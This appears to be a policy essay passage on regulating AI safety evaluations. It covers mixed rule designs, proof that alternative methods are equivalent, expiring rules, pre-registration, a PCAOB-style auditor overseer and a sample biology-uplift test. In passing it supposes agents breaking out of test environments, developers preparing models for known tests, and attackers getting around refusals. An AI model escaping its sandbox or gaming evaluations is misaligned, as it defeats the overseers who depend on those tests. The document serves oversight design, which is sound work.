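Regulation can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators started with specific requirements for power plants, but moved towards principles from the 1990s because the requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that AI differs greatly in one respect. The US military developed nuclear technology, so the first regulators knew more about it than the industry did, whereas AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies they oversee.

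Some of the knowledge missing in 2024 now exists, so a regulator could start by turning the agreed practices in the International Network's guidance into rules and leave the rest as principles.

### Strict about people and reports, free about methods

The simplest mixed design sets minimum standards for the evaluator and the report, but not for the test itself. AEF-1 comes close to this, and a regulator could add STREAM's list of disclosures. Both cover things that outsiders can check and that change slowly, so the rules should stay useful for a long time.

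This design still allows weak tests that evaluators describe well, much as toxicologists found with bisphenol A. The public is then safe only if a competent reader notices the weakness and can act on it.

A narrow scope can cause the same problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can technically keep its commitments while important risks go unexamined, and they want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry after it has started. If an evaluator hired to test a model's knowledge of viruses notices that the model is unusually good at designing toxins, the contract should allow the evaluator to investigate that too.

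### Proving that another method is as good

A regulator can prescribe a method and still let evaluators use a different one if they prove that it works equally well. The US rules for small aircraft allow this, but the payment-card industry has a more explicit procedure.

PCI DSS is the security standard for companies that handle card payments. Version 4.0, which the industry's standards council published in 2022, offers two ways to meet most of its requirements. Under the defined approach, a company does what the standard prescribes. For passwords, this normally means requiring at least 12 characters, with both letters and numbers. Under the customised approach, the company can meet a stated objective in another way. The objective for passwords is that attackers cannot guess them by making huge numbers of attempts.

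A company that chooses the customised approach has to document its alternative, analyse the risk and show by testing that the alternative works. An assessor then devises tests for that alternative. Some requirements have no customised option. For instance, a shop may not store a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, however well it protects the code.

For an AI evaluation, the regulator might publish a basic elicitation routine that specifies the prompts, tools and number of attempts. An evaluator who thought they had a better routine would run both on the same model and questions. If the basic routine scored 52% and the new one 61%, the new one would be acceptable for that model.

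Running both procedures every time would take testing time that evaluators rarely have. If they showed only once, on last year's models, that the two were equivalent, they would save time but could not be sure the result held for the next model. A sensible compromise might be to repeat the comparison with each new generation of models.

The route also has to be cheap enough for small evaluators to use. The card industry intends its customised approach for companies with strong risk management, and small evaluators might likewise stick with the basic routine because they could not afford to prove that another method is better. If developers chose the assessors who judged equivalence, they could look for lenient ones, who would approve methods worse than the basic routine.

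### Rules that expire

A regulator can also put an end date on a rule. Most regulations made by Australia's federal government lapse after about ten years unless somebody remakes them, which forces officials to review old rules they might otherwise forget. An AI test would need to expire much sooner.

Manheim and colleagues give examples of how quickly AI systems change. In less than a year, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, let ChatGPT accept images and then connected it to an image generator. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT ran several copies of a model together to carry out plans with many steps, which people had assumed models that only produced text could not do. An audit standard written for the first version of ChatGPT would not have covered any of these changes.

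In that case, the standard went out of date when AutoGPT appeared, so an important change in the technology would have been a better trigger for review than a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues propose such a trigger for audit findings, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change in a model's abilities should count. Reviewing after every small update would take up nearly all of evaluators' time, but if only major releases counted, a developer could make a large change through many small updates without triggering a review.

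An overworked regulator may also let a rule expire without replacing it, or renew it without reading it. The harm from a lapse depends on which part of the evaluation the rule covers. Without a rule about prompts, evaluators could fall back on the general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and might even do better. But if a rule about sealing off the test environment expired, agents might break into other people's computers, so such a rule should stay in force until a new one replaces it.

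### Plans registered in advance

Medicine has the longest experience with pre-registration. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other practices changed in the same period, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers had been picking favourable outcomes to report.

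Registration helps much less if nobody compares the plan with the report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found only nine that reported their outcomes as planned.

Before testing, AI evaluators could register their scoring rules, how they will treat refusals and cheating, how many runs they will make, and what result would change their conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering audit protocols, mainly because readers can then tell whether a conclusion came from a real test or from reasoning constructed afterwards.

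A registered plan would fix which figure is the main result, and the evaluator could report anything else as unplanned. The plan should not limit what evaluators may publish. Readers learned much more about GPT-5.6 Sol from the three estimates METR published than they would have from its usual one alone.

Pre-registration suits outside evaluators better than developers. An outsider's access to the model starts on a known date, so anyone can see whether the plan came first. A developer's staff test a model throughout its training, so they could run an evaluation privately, look at the score and then register the plan. Outside evaluators also need to keep the plan from the developer until testing is over, or the developer could prepare the model for the tests. They could deposit a sealed copy with a government institute.

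### An overseer for the auditors

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these ideas. Every audit would follow the same steps: agreeing the scope, getting access, gathering evidence, checking it and reporting. Within those steps, auditors would choose their own measures, decide how to elicit the model's abilities and set the criteria for success. They would record enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work.

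Auditors with this kind of freedom may become careless, so an independent body would audit their work. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit able to pay better than the government. It would write standards subject to government approval and inspect auditors' work, and it could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To limit the influence of AI companies and auditors, many of its board members would come from outside both industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint them.

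One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would partly solve the problem with elicitation. If the second team gets a much higher score from the same model, the first team missed something, and the overseer has measured a result that was previously too costly to measure, without having to prescribe a method or judge anyone's prompts. However, two teams with the same habits could still miss the same ability.

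Repeating audits is expensive, so the overseer could repeat only a few. Suppose an evaluator can save $100,000 by cutting corners on an audit, the overseer repeats one audit in ten, and a repeat exposes the problem half the time. The chance of getting caught is 5%, so the fine would have to exceed $2 million to make this unprofitable on average. Many nonprofit evaluators could not pay that much, so the threat of losing accreditation would probably deter them better.

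The accounting board's record is mixed. Its inspectors reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, two decades after Congress created the board, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Firms can also game inspections. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect and altered past work before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams.

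Overseers also face a practical limit in AI, because a second team can repeat an audit only with the same version of the model, possibly months later, and the developer's cooperation. A rule that developers must keep the tested version available for a year would be a small burden on them and would make repeat audits possible.

### One biology test, part by part

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person to make a known pathogen. An outside evaluator gives the model written questions about failed laboratory experiments, much like OpenAI's troubleshooting test. The theory suggests roughly this division:

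| Part of the evaluation | Fix in advance | Leave to the evaluator, who describes and justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Every developer must test for it | Which laboratory steps would stop a novice |
| The questions | Some stay unseen until the final run; outside experts check a sample for errors | The questions themselves |
| The model | The release version, and one without safeguards | Any other versions |
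| Elicitation | A basic routine and a minimum number of attempts | Everything beyond that |
| Scoring | The evaluator registers the marking guide first and has experts check the marking | What the marking guide contains |
| The threshold | How to calculate it, and who approves it | How other evidence affects the conclusion |
| The evaluator | Independence, expertise, enough time and access | Who does what within the team |
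| Safe conduct | Secure storage, and limits on who sees dangerous answers | Extra precautions |
| The report | A list of disclosures, with sensitive details going to a government institute | Explanations and doubts |

A regulator has little reason to fix the questions, because they would leak or become too easy, and the rule would be unlikely to last for 13 evaluations. The regulator can fix how evaluators look after questions, since the same advice will apply to next year's set.

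It is more important that evaluators choose their scoring rules in advance than that they all choose the same ones. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, whether GPT-5.4 fell above or below the warning line depended on how refusals were scored. An evaluator could defend either method, but should have to choose one before seeing the score. The regulator could also require everyone to count refusals as questions the model could have answered, because an attacker may find a way around them.

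A formula for the threshold will last longer than a fixed number. OpenAI calculated its threshold for the troubleshooting test from experts' scores. If an evaluator writes easier questions, the old number will be too low to mean anything, but new experts can take the new test and the same formula will produce a higher threshold. Using a formula costs more, because somebody has to recruit experts for each new test.

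The basic elicitation routine would be a minimum standard, like the floor on bank capital. An evaluator could use a different routine instead if they showed on recent models that it works better.

The finding should have an end date, and it should lapse early if the outside world changes enough. Manheim and colleagues point out that a model that poses no risk of bioterrorism now may pose one later, when people can use it with better biological design tools. This could happen even if the developer changed nothing and the original test was sound.

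### Where reasonable people would still differ

People who accept all of this could still disagree about how cautious to be. Suppose one person thinks that releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 100 times as bad as the drawbacks of adding them. That person would want the safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous were above 1%. Someone who thinks it would be only 20 times as bad would want them above 5%. If the chance were 3%, the two would make opposite decisions from the same evidence. More testing might change the 3% estimate, but it would not establish how bad an attack would be or how much to value the benefits of an earlier release.

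They could also disagree about whether the basic elicitation routine should be compulsory. Someone who thinks many evaluators would otherwise try a single prompt has good reason to want that. But the routine takes time, and SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra. If a compulsory routine had taken three of them, its experts would have had one day to try their own ideas, which are probably the most valuable thing they offer. With 20 days, they would have had 17 left, so the objection to a compulsory routine is strongest for people who expect short deadlines to continue.

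A written test may also be too poor a substitute for real laboratory work. The regulator could instead require a study in which novices attempt harmless versions of the work with and without the model's help. This would give far better evidence, but it would cost much more and take so much longer that developers might release several models before it finished. A regulator might therefore require the study only for models that score above some level on the written test. This would save money, but it works only if the written test rarely misses a dangerous model, which is hard to know without also running the study on some models that scored below that level.

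Finally, people disagree about how much regulators know. Schuett and colleagues assumed in 2024 that government had limited expertise and that developers were best placed to improve safety practices. The UK institute now employs staff who build and run their own tests, so someone who trusts it to write a good elicitation routine could favour moving to rules sooner. A regulator without such staff would do better to start with rules for the evaluator, the report and safe conduct, and hire people who can judge the rest.
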